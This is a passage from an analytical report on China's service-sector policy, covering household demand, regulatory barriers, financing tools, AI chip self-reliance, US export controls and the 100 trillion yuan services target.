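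The other main cause is limited social insurance, according to IMF economist Daniel Garcia-Macia's *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* (2026). A farmer with a small pension and little medical cover has to save for old age and for an operation that may never happen, which economists call precautionary saving. A new care home nearby won't change the farmer's behaviour if the farmer can't afford the fees.

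The commerce ministry's research academy also supports the demand explanation, making much the same argument in the report that documents the lack of care beds. It says that insurance payments for health, education and old age are generally low, and that families save against these risks by cutting back on culture, tourism, sport and home help. It also puts rural disposable income per person at 43.3% of the urban level.

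The IMF estimates that higher social spending, especially in rural areas, and faster reform of *hukou* could raise consumption by up to 3% of GDP in the medium term. *Hukou* is the household registration system, which ties many public services to a person's official home. According to more detailed IMF estimates reported by the Lokmat Times, an Indian news outlet, doubling rural social spending would add a cumulative 2.4 percentage points of GDP to consumption over five years, and giving urban status to 200 million rural migrants could add another 0.6.

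Three per cent of 2025 GDP was about 4.2 trillion yuan, and a little under 2 trillion of that would go to services at the present mix of spending. The IMF assumes in its estimates that people save less when they have better protection. Its staff acknowledge that stimulus could fail if people expect later cuts or tax rises, or remain too uncertain to spend.

Prices suggest that most of the economy is not short of supply. On average, consumer prices did not rise in 2025, and the GDP deflator, the broadest measure of prices, had fallen for ten quarters in a row. Inflation excluding food and energy had reached 1.2% by December, partly because jewellery prices rose sharply. Business surveys also showed weak employment, mostly in construction and services. If services of every kind were in short supply, providers would be raising prices and hiring. These averages can still hide a severe shortage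 of nurseries, which employ few people compared with shops and restaurants.

Travel fits the demand explanation better. According to the academy, Chinese residents made 6.52 billion domestic trips in 2025, up 16.2% from the year before, and spent 6.3 trillion yuan on them, up 9.5%. Spending per trip therefore fell by about 6%, to roughly 970 yuan. People evidently found places to go but chose cheaper trips or paid lower prices. Over the May Day holiday, however, spending grew slightly faster than the number of trips.

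In *China: Boosting Consumption In March?*, the consultancy Continuum Economics expected consumption to remain modest in 2026 and the economy to grow by 4.4%. It listed a better safety net, *hukou* reform and temporary handouts or subsidies as ways to raise spending. It relied on IMF research to explain why Chinese households save so much, so its agreement with the IMF adds little independent evidence.

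Chinese officials told the IMF that increases in social spending should depend on economic development and what the public finances can sustain, and that better jobs and incomes would do most for consumption. Their concern about the public finances is reasonable, since the IMF put the 2025 government deficit at 8.7% of GDP on its broad measure. For 2026, the IMF proposed extra pensions and other benefits worth about 0.8% of GDP. Cuts to off-budget public investment and industrial subsidies would offset much of the cost of its whole package. The officials saw room to cut subsidies that fall outside national priorities, but they intended to keep supporting new priority industries.

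The disagreement is partly about where to start. Officials hope that growing service firms will hire people, who will then earn and spend more. The IMF's reasoning implies that those firms may not expand until they have enough customers. Much also depends on how many workers the firms would hire, since the government wants them to use AI and they might grow without adding many jobs.

Household saving is also only part of what holds services back, because households buy only part of what the sector produces. Beijing Review put the value added of producer services at 42.18 trillion yuan in 2025, just over half of the sector. Weak household spending affects these services only indirectly, for example when a shop with falling sales cancels its advertising. More than three years of falling producer prices have probably also made manufacturers reluctant to pay for design or consulting. Neither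 the IMF's estimates for social spending nor the academy's count of care beds shows whether specialised business services are scarce.

The same doubt applies to AI. A travel agency that uses an AI agent to plan tours in half the time does not automatically gain customers. It gains them if the tours improve, or if it passes on the savings and cautious families can afford to go. The planners' best reply to the claim that extra supply will find no buyers is that AI could make services cheaper, but this depends on AI raising productivity in practice. The academy found that much of the AI and virtual reality in consumer services has so far been for display and publicity, and that firms have not built it deeply into their operations.

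### Entry barriers and official prices

A provider can have customers and money but lack permission to operate or a reason to expand. The academy's best example is museums. Tickets for popular museums sell out, clear evidence of unmet demand. But most museums are public institutions whose income goes into one government account and whose budgets come from another, so longer hours bring them extra costs and little reward. Poor households and scarce capital don't explain this shortage. The longer opening hours at 1,200 museums in the summer of 2026 suggest that officials can reduce it when they choose to.

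Car owners may make only a narrow range of modifications to their vehicles, and the approvals are complicated and vary by region. Several departments regulate yachts. The academy also wants certified cooks to be allowed to prepare meals in customers' homes after registering with the market regulator. These markets are unlikely to add trillions of yuan, so barriers can explain much of the gap only if they also hold back larger fields such as hospitals, education and telecommunications. Rules on foreign entry affect some of those fields too.

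The IMF's directors also support opening up services. They want "competitive neutrality", meaning equal treatment of firms regardless of who owns them, and they see such reforms as a key way to prevent a large decline in medium-term growth. This is compatible with the IMF's emphasis on household demand, since higher pensions could raise spending within a year or two, while new competitors take longer to improve productivity.

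The State Council's executive meeting on 23 October accepted much of the argument that barriers hold services back. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the meeting called for removing hidden barriers to private investment, reducing barriers to market access and making steady progress on price reform in public utilities. Hidden barriers are requirements that shut out firms without openly banning them, such as a tender that demands years of experience with one city government. Xinhua's English report, *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), includes market access and private investment but leaves out price reform.

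Fu Yifu, a researcher at Su Shang Bank, told the Shanghai Securities News that policy had moved from encouraging a larger service sector to removing institutional obstacles and improving supply. Fu said officials set the theme at the April conference, called for support tailored to different industries at the July meeting, and turned to bottlenecks at the October meeting. Liu Tao, at the State Council's Development Research Center, sees a particular problem in digital services, which change faster than the rules and often fall under several departments.

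None of this commits the government to removing a particular barrier. Xinhua's reports on the October meeting list no rules to repeal and give no deadline. Ministers were still asking for obstacles to be removed, although the academy notes that another State Council meeting had asked for a systematic clean-up of unreasonable limits on consumption fifteen months earlier, in July 2025.

There is less evidence on price controls than on entry barriers. If officials set a fee below what a service costs, the provider loses money on every extra customer and has no reason to expand without a subsidy. Raising the fee may shorten queues. But "public utilities" usually refers to services such as water, gas, heating and public transport, so the October wording does not show that officials see the same problem in hospitals or care homes. Higher utility bills would also leave households with less to spend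 on other services, a serious drawback if weak demand is the main problem.

A week earlier, on 16 October, the State Council had discussed a draft amendment to the Pricing Law. Xinhua reports that the draft improves the procedures for official price-setting and defines improper pricing more clearly. Ministers also called for action against disorderly price-cutting, including on online platforms. Firms are more likely to sell below cost when they have too much capacity or too few buyers. The government may therefore have to deal with official prices too low to encourage supply in some fields, and market prices too low for firms to survive in others.

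### What the government's tools can change

Yao lists four financial tools from the guidelines: interest subsidies on loans, relending, government investment funds and wider use of real estate investment trusts. All of them make it cheaper or easier for providers to raise capital. With an interest subsidy, the government pays part of a borrower's interest. A one-percentage-point subsidy on a loan of 10 million yuan saves a care home 100,000 yuan a year, which is useful if the home can fill its rooms. In relending, the central bank lends to commercial banks on favourable terms so that they will lend to chosen fields. Government investment funds buy stakes in companies, which suits those that cannot promise fixed repayments.

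A real estate investment trust owns buildings and pays most of the rent to its investors. A logistics company can sell a warehouse to a trust and use the money to build another. The trust still needs tenants who can pay, so weak demand for services lowers its income.

These tools fit the planners' diagnosis much better than the IMF's. They may be most useful to small firms, which have the greatest trouble borrowing. Wu Yu and Ren Jun (2026) reported in *Central Bank and Seven Other Bodies Strengthen Financial Support for Services* that, under the September finance measures, lenders are to rely less on heavy assets and collateral and to reach more small firms and self-employed people. But a bank that lends without collateral has to look more closely at a borrower's future sales. If families are cutting back, many service firms' expected sales will still be too weak for them to get a loan.

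Credit for the sector as a whole does not look especially scarce. Medium- and long-term loans to services were 6.4% higher in June 2026 than a year earlier, while investment in the sector fell. This suggests that cheaper credit alone will not revive investment, though the comparison is loose because the investment figure ends three months later than the loan figure and is distorted by property.

Long-term care insurance, which the guidelines also cover, helps pay for care when people can no longer look after themselves, so it gives providers paying customers and gives families less reason to save. Chinese officials told the IMF that they subsidize interest on some consumer loans. The subsidies make borrowing cheaper but do not protect families from large hospital bills.

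China addresses weak demand mainly through a separate document, the *15th Five-Year Plan for Expanding Consumption* (2026), which the State Council approved on 2 July. Wang calls it the first national plan devoted to consumption. By 2030 the State Council wants annual retail sales of about 60 trillion yuan and a markedly higher ratio of household consumption to GDP. It also wants services to make up a steadily rising share of household spending. Only the retail target is numerical, and retail sales include goods and restaurant meals but exclude most other services. China could therefore meet the target through strong sales of cars and phones while households bought little more care, education or entertainment.

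Most of the plan's early measures concern supply. The first seven items cover services, including elderly care, childcare, tourism and health, and the next ones cover goods and new kinds of consumption such as AI devices. Jobs, incomes and social insurance come after sixteen other items. The State Council wants to raise the minimum wage steadily, increase basic pensions for urban and rural residents gradually, and raise medical insurance subsidies by a reasonable amount. The IMF recommends steps in this direction, but the clauses do not specify amounts.

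The plan's goal for incomes makes social insurance especially important. The State Council wants household incomes to grow in step with the economy. If they do, their share of GDP will stay roughly constant, and consumption can rise as a share of GDP only if households save a smaller share of their income. For example, if households receive 60% of GDP and spend two-thirds of it, consumption is 40% of GDP. To raise that to 45%, they would have to spend three-quarters of their income. Better services might lead them to spend that much, as the planners hope, but such a large change probably also requires better protection against illness and old age.

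Later meetings added parts of that protection. In July the State Council called for new forms of social insurance for people in flexible work, according to Xinhua. In October it called for public services to follow changes in where people live, which could help rural migrants much as *hukou* reform would. On 6 November it called for broader social assistance, including care and other services for people in need. Publicly funded care addresses both supply and demand, because it gives providers paid work and serves people who could not otherwise afford it. Xinhua's reports on the three meetings give no spending figures for these measures. The extra benefits in the IMF's proposal for 2026 would cost about 1.2 trillion yuan.

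### Data that would tell the explanations apart

Prices, waiting lists, vacancies and saving should behave differently depending on what limits services.

| Data | Too few good services | Households unwilling or unable to pay | Rules keep providers out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Rise for good providers | Flat or falling, with frequent discounts | Flat where officials set them, high where licensed firms have few rivals |
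| Waiting lists | Long, shorter after new investment | Short, even at good providers | Long, even when investors want to enter |
| Vacancies | Few at good providers | Many, even at good providers | Few at public or licensed providers |
| Household saving | Falls when better services open | Falls when pensions, insurance or house prices improve | Falls after a rule changes |

National and city-wide vacancy rates can hide the shortage that planners describe. For example, a city may have hundreds of empty beds in low-quality care homes and a two-year wait at the best one. If the only empty beds are in expensive homes, the city still lacks affordable care, and the government could respond by subsidising families or paying for cheaper homes. Vacancy figures would therefore be more useful if they included the quality and fee of each bed or nursery place.

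On present evidence, weak demand better explains the sector's general condition. Prices are flat, businesses report slack, and travellers are spending less per trip. Scarcity probably matters more in elderly care and childcare, though the academy thinks private investors cannot fill those gaps alone because the services have a strong public role. If the academy is right, public money would help more than cheap loans. Barriers clearly explain the queues at museums, but their total cost is unknown. The evidence on business services is too thin to choose between the explanations.

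Local experiments could give better answers. If one county raises pensions while a similar county does not, researchers can compare what happens to saving and spending on services. If one city lifts a licensing rule, they can see whether new firms enter and waiting lists shrink. In October the State Council supported letting suitable places try new approaches first, and it asked for a better statistical system for services. The academy wants city-level figures on retail sales of services and more data sharing between ministries. Researchers would also need data on waiting lists and vacancy rates from before each experiment, so local governments would have to start collecting it now.

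## AI self-reliance and the use of foreign technology

AI can lower the cost of services only if firms have reliable, affordable access to it. That access depends on chips, software and models, and Chinese leaders want China to be able to supply all of them itself. They also want foreign companies to run more hospitals, telecoms services and laboratories in China, and these companies often bring their own technology.

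### The pledge of April 2026

Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang called for AI self-reliance on 29 April 2026, in his keynote speech at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou. Ding belongs to the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest leadership group. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026) lists five themes from the speech: self-reliance, practical use, coordination across the AI industry, international cooperation and safety. According to the translation in Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026), Ding said that Chinese AI must innovate independently "to have the confidence to withstand any containment or suppression", and called for "full-chain breakthroughs in core technologies".

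The pledge is not part of the guidelines, which the State Council had published eight days earlier. Xinhua's report of the speech does not mention the guidelines. The State Council stresses openness in their opening section, but not self-reliance.

On 1 May, Semafor's *China doubles down on pledge for AI self-reliance* (2026) covered the speech, the guidelines and a blocked American takeover in one short item. It refers to pledges by "Chinese authorities", but the only official it quotes, whom it does not name, is evidently Ding.

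The takeover was Meta's planned purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that began in China. The NDRC blocked it a few days after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model on 24 April, according to Marina Zhang's (2026) commentary for the Australia-China Relations Institute. Semafor had some reason to group these events, because the NDRC also coordinates the services guidelines and Ding had closed the national services conference three weeks before the speech.

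Local plans for the services campaign also promote self-reliance. Shanghai's municipal government calls for faster work on "key core software technologies", a standard phrase for products where China depends on foreign suppliers. Songjiang district is more explicit and lists *xinchuang*, the official programme for replacing foreign computer hardware and software with Chinese products.

### How the aim developed

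Ding's first two themes match what Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's wider leadership body, a year earlier. The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, with an expert lecture and a speech by Xi. Its session on 25 April 2025 was the first on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told members to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications".

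Xi asked for concentrated work on high-end chips and foundational software. He also asked for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, which roughly means one that no foreign company or government can switch off. He told members to face the gaps between China and its rivals, and listed government procurement among the policies that should support AI.

The AI Plus opinions followed in August. In them, the State Council called for more computing power and stressed open-source AI, which other countries can also use. In November, Caixin (2025) interpreted the 15th Five-Year Plan, then still being prepared, as showing a stronger determination to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and linked this to American controls on AI chips.

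The third part of the final plan, from March 2026, covers self-reliance in technology. It calls for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and other fields, and for more government purchases of products that Chinese firms have developed themselves. The next part, on AI, calls for hardware and software under Chinese control and for the spread of AI agents through software, finance, business services, transport and logistics. A logistics company can serve both aims by using a Chinese product if it is good enough. If a foreign one is better or cheaper, officials have to decide which aim matters more.

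Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told a US House committee in April 2026 that China was working on every layer of AI, from chips to applications. He said its policymakers wanted AI as a useful tool more than they wanted artificial general intelligence (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). On that view, a self-reliance policy that left Chinese firms with less useful AI would defeat its own purpose.

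### From the application down to the chip factory

Suppose a chain of clinics wants an agent that turns doctors' notes into patient records and insurance claims. The staff use only the application, but it relies on a large model, which runs on programming frameworks (software that turns the model into instructions for chips), usually in a cloud company's data centre. The data centre needs AI chips, and the factory that makes the chips needs specialised machines. Full self-reliance would require a good Chinese supplier at every layer. In late 2026 China is strong in applications and models but much weaker in chips and the machines that make them.

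Applications have to fit Chinese insurance rules, medical forms and payment systems, which gives local software companies an advantage. Foreign competition is also limited because leading American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China.

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, though researchers at Stanford University wrote in April that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Their comparison covered research and citations as well as models. The lag probably matters little for writing up clinic notes, but it matters more to a software company whose foreign rivals have better programming tools.

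Chinese developers say that limited computing power holds them back. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports from an event that the developer MiniMax held in Shanghai on 6 December. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and called limited computing power the biggest constraint on it. MiniMax redesigned the whole system so that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculations, and used solid-state drives for computation as well as storage. These changes made the model 55 times as efficient as it had been two months earlier.

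Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese companies were using both hardware and open models to work around the shortage of computing power. Customers can benefit because a model that needs less computing costs less to run, for example on each patient record.

Programming frameworks are hard to replace because developers around the world have built their models for Nvidia's chips and for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them. A company that moves a model to a Huawei chip may have to rewrite and retest its underlying code. Huawei offers its own framework, MindSpore. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has developed FlagOS, which lets one version of a model run on many kinds of chip. FlagOS supports 35 chips from 21 manufacturers, according to Jeong's (2026) article *China Speeds Up AI Development on Its Own Chips* on the Korean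 news site iNews24.

Chinese firms are also adapting their chips to new models sooner. More than ten chipmakers had SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B running on 17 November, the day of its release, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The name suggests a model with about nine billion parameters, the internal numbers a model adjusts as it learns. That is small, so it was easier to get running than a leading model would be.

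China has large cloud operators of its own, but they have to fill their data centres with weaker chips. State-owned China Telecom recently invited bids for about 5,248 AI servers, according to the Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026). The servers are for "supernodes", which connect the chips in many servers so that they work as one large computer. If each server holds eight chips, a common number, the order comes to about 42,000 chips. Linking more chips can make up for the weakness of each one, but this takes more electricity and networking equipment.

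Several companies have now trained large models on Chinese chips. China Telecom used 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to train Xing 4.1 Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model released in early December. Jeong reports that China Telecom also used MindSpore at every stage, and that adapting the model and training system to the chips made training 15–30% faster. The delivery company Meituan finished training LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 domestic chips in June. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has completed the first and largest stage of training for its Seed-OSS model on Chinese chips. China can clearly train large models without American chips, but we can't tell from these projects how much more it costs.

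Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Its next chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027. Huawei is already looking for customers in Malaysia and Egypt, which could leave fewer chips for China if its factories cannot meet demand. Nvidia expects no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its fourth quarter, Chen reports, so Chinese chipmakers face little foreign competition at home.

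AI chips also need fast memory. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading memory maker, had revenue of 118.71 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times the figure a year earlier. In *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, Zhang Weilan (2026) reported that the company's chief executive attributed the growth to higher output and higher prices during a shortage that began in 2025. CXMT's production has therefore grown much less than its revenue. The high prices also make AI servers more expensive for Chinese buyers.

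China is least self-reliant in chip-making machines. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and it cannot sell them to China. Chinese factories have to make AI chips with older equipment, which tends to raise costs and yield fewer working chips per batch. Even a clinic that uses a Chinese application, model and cloud depends indirectly on foreign machines.

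### American export controls

The US government has tightened its controls on several of these layers. In 2022 it restricted exports of advanced computing chips and chip-making equipment to China. In 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (the fast kind that AI chips use), more equipment and software tools. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, American officials shifted over these years from mainly asking which companies might obtain a technology to asking what limits China's AI capability as a whole.

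The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns chip rental. A Chinese company that could not import the best American chips could still rent them in, for example, a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. The rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expected much closer scrutiny of chip sales to data centres abroad.

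According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for customers with American headquarters.

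Another part of the rule covers factories outside China that make or package chips for designers the US government has not approved. These factories now have fewer ways to show that a chip is not subject to the controls. A Chinese designer may therefore have to use a factory in China, where chip production is limited mainly by a lack of good machines.

A chain of clinics is unlikely to use "significant" computing itself, but the rule could still affect it through its suppliers. If a Chinese model developer loses the chips it rents in Malaysia, it has to compete for scarce ones in China, and it may raise its prices or limit how much each customer can use.

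American controls explain only part of the shortage. Nvidia restarted production of the H200, a chip from an earlier generation, in March 2026 after Chinese customers placed orders, and the internet company Tencent signalled it would buy some. Yet the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China. Trivium China concludes that Beijing is keeping the chips out. The Global Times blamed Nvidia for demanding full payment in advance with no refunds, which it called unfair when American policy is unpredictable. Both explanations could be true, since few buyers would pay in advance for chips that either government might block.

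### The arguments for and against

Past American controls show that the risk of losing foreign supplies is real, but it varies by product. Chips already in a Chinese data centre keep working after a ban, which gives the operator years to replace them, whereas a rented foreign service can stop at once. A service firm that wants to protect itself should therefore worry about foreign remote services before it worries about who made the chips in its servers.

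Data security is a weaker argument for Chinese chips than for Chinese data centres. A clinic has good reasons to keep patient records away from a foreign cloud company, but it can do that even with foreign chips, by running the model on servers in China that it or a trusted supplier controls. Foreign chips could also have hidden flaws that a clinic can't easily check for. Chinese chips can have flaws too, although a foreign government would have less chance to plant them.

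Supporters also argue that chipmakers need a home market. Large orders pay for research, and customers find faults that engineers miss in the laboratory. Software developers have more reason to support a chip that many people use. This is probably why officials want domestic products in ordinary use before those products match Nvidia's, and why MIIT encourages secure domestic hardware and software in its campaign for AI providers.

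In July 2025, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission offered to pay up to 10% of the cost of building computing facilities that use Chinese technology. At the full rate, the subsidy covers the difference if such a facility costs about 11% more than one of equal performance that uses foreign technology. If the difference is larger, the builder or its customers pay the rest.

The commission also set aside 600 million yuan in vouchers for renting computing power. The city covers up to 30% of the rent, and together with its districts it can cover a small young firm's entire rent for up to a year. Another 300 million yuan in vouchers helps firms use other companies' models, covering up to half the value of each contract, to a maximum of 5 million yuan. The clauses on these two vouchers do not require Chinese chips. The city sensibly supports domestic chips when someone builds a data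 centre but lets service firms use whatever chips work for them.

The main argument against keeping foreign chips out is that protecting chipmakers harms AI developers and their customers. Trivium China calls the refusal of H200s "a huge mistake". It puts Chinese AI labs' revenue at roughly a hundredth of their American rivals' and says that a shortage of computing power is limiting their growth. The AI industry has been warning for months that it lacks the chips to serve its customers. Trivium argues that depriving AI developers of chips will not build a chip industry, because they are the chipmakers' main customers.

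That shortage could slow the adoption of AI in services. A developer without enough chips has to turn customers away, charge more or offer a smaller model. Large banks and internet companies can sign long contracts for computing, while a small travel agency has to use whatever capacity is left. This conflicts with the State Council's aim of spreading AI widely.

If 21 chipmakers each write their own basic software and adapt every new model to their own chips, they repeat a great deal of engineering. FlagOS can reduce this repetition, and competition may improve the chips and lower their price. But provinces and state funds may also keep weak manufacturers in business, which would spread scarce engineers and factory capacity over too many designs.

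China has a strong case for developing its own AI chips but a much weaker one for shutting out Nvidia's H200s. It could import some H200s and still reserve part of government demand for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Private companies might then return to Nvidia whenever they could, leaving domestic chipmakers with reluctant state customers. Whether that harm would outweigh a year or two of scarce computing power depends on how quickly Chinese chips improve, which outsiders can't judge well from announcements and sales figures.

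### Open-weight models

China's position is better in models, partly because many of its developers release open-weight models. Others can download, run and adapt these because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. Caixin noted that Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-source model, the day before the State Council published the guidelines.

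An open-weight model removes much of the clinics' risk of being cut off, because nobody can withdraw a copy already on their server. Patient records can also stay in the building, and if one cloud company raises its price, the clinics can move the same model to another. An American open-weight model would have the same advantages, so a model's nationality matters less once its weights are public. However, a foreign developer could still stop releasing new versions.

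Models with open weights still need chips to run. An agent that handles thousands of consultations a day needs computing power for each one, and large models need several chips working together. A firm that downloads a free model mostly replaces its dependence on the developer with dependence on whoever supplies the computing power.

Developers also have to pay to develop their next models. A company that gives away a model's weights lets other firms sell access to the model, often at lower prices. This may be one reason Chinese labs earn so little, along with the shortage of chips. Service firms benefit from free models, but would lose out if developers ran out of money or stopped releasing weights.

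### Foreign hospitals, telecoms and trade zones

The guidelines also expand trials of foreign entry into value-added telecommunications, biotechnology and wholly foreign-owned hospitals. According to the gov.cn summary, they call for better management of the "negative list" for cross-border trade in services, which names the services China restricts and leaves the rest open. In February, the commerce ministry had updated a catalogue of services it wants to import. These include research and development, design, testing, intellectual property and digital technology, according to China Daily's *Catalog of services imports to expand* (2026).

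Officials have practical reasons for opening up. A commentary on Huanqiu described a shortage of high-end medical, insurance, education and training services, which leads some wealthy people to buy them abroad. Foreign hospitals operating in China could keep some of that spending in the country. In April 2025 the health official Jiao Yahui said China had more than 150 joint-venture or wholly foreign-owned medical institutions, and over 1,500 medical staff from abroad working there for short periods, according to the Fujian newspaper Haixia Metropolis News (2025). These numbers are very small for a country of 1.4 billion people.

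China can open a service to foreign owners and still pursue self-reliance in AI. For example, a German hospital group can open in Shanghai and run its appointments on a Chinese model and Huawei chips. The two policies conflict when the group wants to use the system it already has at home, because staff might need to send scans or records abroad and the AI tool behind the system may not be available in China. The group then has to buy and test a second system for its Chinese hospitals, which makes its experience elsewhere less useful.

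Biotechnology companies face a similar problem when they test a drug in several countries and want to analyse all the results together at their headquarters. GMT8 Press reported that the guidelines call for better services to assess whether data exports follow the rules and to certify their security, which suggests that the State Council expects some such transfers. Health officials have also been cautious about sharing data within China. Jiao said that trial areas could explore shared medical databases, provided they protected data and patients' privacy.

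Letting foreign companies into value-added telecommunications, a licensing category that covers many internet and data-centre services, could even help Chinese chipmakers. If a foreign cloud company builds a data centre in Shanghai, American controls still restrict the chips it can bring in, so it might have to buy from Huawei. It could also teach its Chinese customers and suppliers how to run large data centres well. Beijing may still refuse to let foreign operators handle sensitive data, which would leave them competing mainly for work such as hosting online shops and games.

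The guidelines also call for demonstration zones for innovation in service trade, which the government announced in May 2026. Xi has told officials to use such zones, along with China's free-trade zones, to test the opening of services before extending it more widely. For AI, the zones could usefully test a quick and predictable procedure for sending business data abroad. A foreign hospital or design firm that cannot connect to its own systems would gain little from lower taxes or cheap offices.

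Shanghai's plan calls for imports and exports of services to exceed 300 billion dollars by 2030 and for faster progress on Chinese software. These goals conflict, since some of the services that China wants to import are digital and a strict preference for domestic products would make the trade target harder to reach. The city can achieve both if foreign firms bring skills and customers while using some Chinese technology.

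### China's draft controls on AI exports

China is also trying to keep some of its own technology. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which let one program use another. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

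The draft matters to Chinese software companies that want foreign customers, but it would barely affect a Chinese clinic that uses AI in China. A company selling a Malaysian port an agent for scheduling cranes would need no licence under the draft if the port used the agent over the internet. The company may need one if the port wants the system on its own servers, for security or because its connection is poor. Ports, banks and hospitals are the customers most likely to insist on using their own servers.

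This could work against the State Council's hope that more Chinese service companies will compete abroad. It could also discourage a foreign hotel chain from developing an AI system in China that it wants to install in its hotels elsewhere. Exporters already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and will until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

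Like the American rule of November, the draft restricts technology for strategic reasons, but it treats remote use differently. The US government is limiting remote access to its chips because China lacks computing power. China would leave remote access to its models open, which lets its companies earn money abroad without handing over the models. Serving foreign customers this way still uses chips, possibly ones that Chinese service firms need.

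### Evidence to look for

A good way to measure the cost of self-reliance is to compare what cloud companies charge to run the same open-weight model in Shanghai and in Frankfurt, for example. If the price in China stayed higher after adjusting for electricity, subsidies and the speed of the service, that would suggest that scarce or weak chips are making AI more expensive for service firms. The comparison should also include waiting times and usage limits, since a low price is little help to a travel agency that cannot get access on a busy day.

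The November rule provides a test of the benefits of investing in domestic chips. If Chinese AI services keep their prices and quality after their suppliers lose rented American chips, the investment will have protected users. If small firms lose access while state companies keep theirs, it will have protected a much narrower group. Researchers would need to separate the effect of the rule from that of the memory shortage, which also raises the cost of computing.

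Repeat orders would be better evidence of the chips' quality than first orders. China Telecom has political reasons to buy Chinese chips, and a subsidy can persuade a private company to try a Huawei server once. If private cloud companies order more after the subsidy ends, the chips are probably good enough for ordinary work. Foreign hospitals in the trial areas could provide similar evidence about software if they choose Chinese systems when the rules let them use their own.

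## How demanding the 100 trillion yuan target is

Annual services output has to rise by about 19 trillion yuan between 2025 and 2030 to reach the State Council's target. The sector can do that while growing more slowly than it has in recent years.

### What the target measures

Officials seem to use "total scale" to mean value added, not revenue. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Fourth Quarter and Full Year* puts the service sector's value added in 2025 at 80.8879 trillion yuan, which rounds to the NDRC's figure for total scale. The difference between revenue and value added can be large. A wedding planner who charges 50,000 yuan and spends 35,000 of it on a hall, food and flowers adds only 15,000 yuan in value.

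News reports give different dollar figures for the target because they use different exchange rates. On 21 April, Yao converted it to $14.67 trillion at 6.8159 yuan to the dollar. Xinhua's figure of $14.58 trillion, from the same day, implies a rate of about 6.86. Caixin's headline figure of $14 trillion drops the decimals. By 30 September the yuan had risen, and China Daily's *Services emerging as key driver* (2026) put the target at $14.83 trillion. At the rate of about 6.72 in Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026), it would be $14.88 trillion. All of these figures use 2026 exchange rates, not forecasts for 2030.

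The 100 trillion yuan figure slightly predates the guidelines. On 8 April, while the national services conference was meeting, China Daily's *China sees steady growth of key service sectors in 2025* (2026) reported that services were expected to exceed 100 trillion yuan during the 2026–2030 plan. The State Council therefore seems to have adopted a figure that officials already expected services to reach.

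### The growth rate it requires

To go from 80.89 trillion yuan to 100 trillion in five years, the sector must grow about 4.3% a year. Hong Qunlian, who heads research on services at an NDRC institute, told Huanqiu that 4.4% would be enough. That rate would bring the sector to 100.3 trillion yuan, so Hong probably rounded up. Hong compared the 4.4% with average growth of 5.8% a year from 2021 to 2025, which makes the target look easy.

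The comparison mixes two kinds of growth. According to notes in China Information News, China's statisticians publish a sector's size in current prices but its growth in constant prices, which remove the effect of inflation or deflation. Hong's 5.8% is in constant prices, since it is the average of the 5.9% a year that Huanqiu reported for 2021–2024 and the official 5.4% for 2025. The target has no stated price basis, but officials will most likely compare it with the published total for 2030, which will be in current prices. If they do, the 4.3% includes price changes.

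The difference matters when prices fall. If a barber gives 100 haircuts at 40 yuan one year and 105 at 38 yuan the next, output grows by 5% in constant prices, but revenue falls from 4,000 yuan to 3,990. A whole sector could likewise report healthy growth in constant prices every year without getting any closer to a target set in yuan.

This happened to part of the Chinese economy in 2025. GDP grew 5.0% in constant prices but only 4.0% in current prices, a figure implied by the National Bureau of Statistics' *The Value Added of the "Three New" Economy in 2025* (2026). Services did better, as the table shows. The table's growth rates in current prices are based on the bureau's revised figure for 2023, final figure for 2024 and preliminary figures since then.

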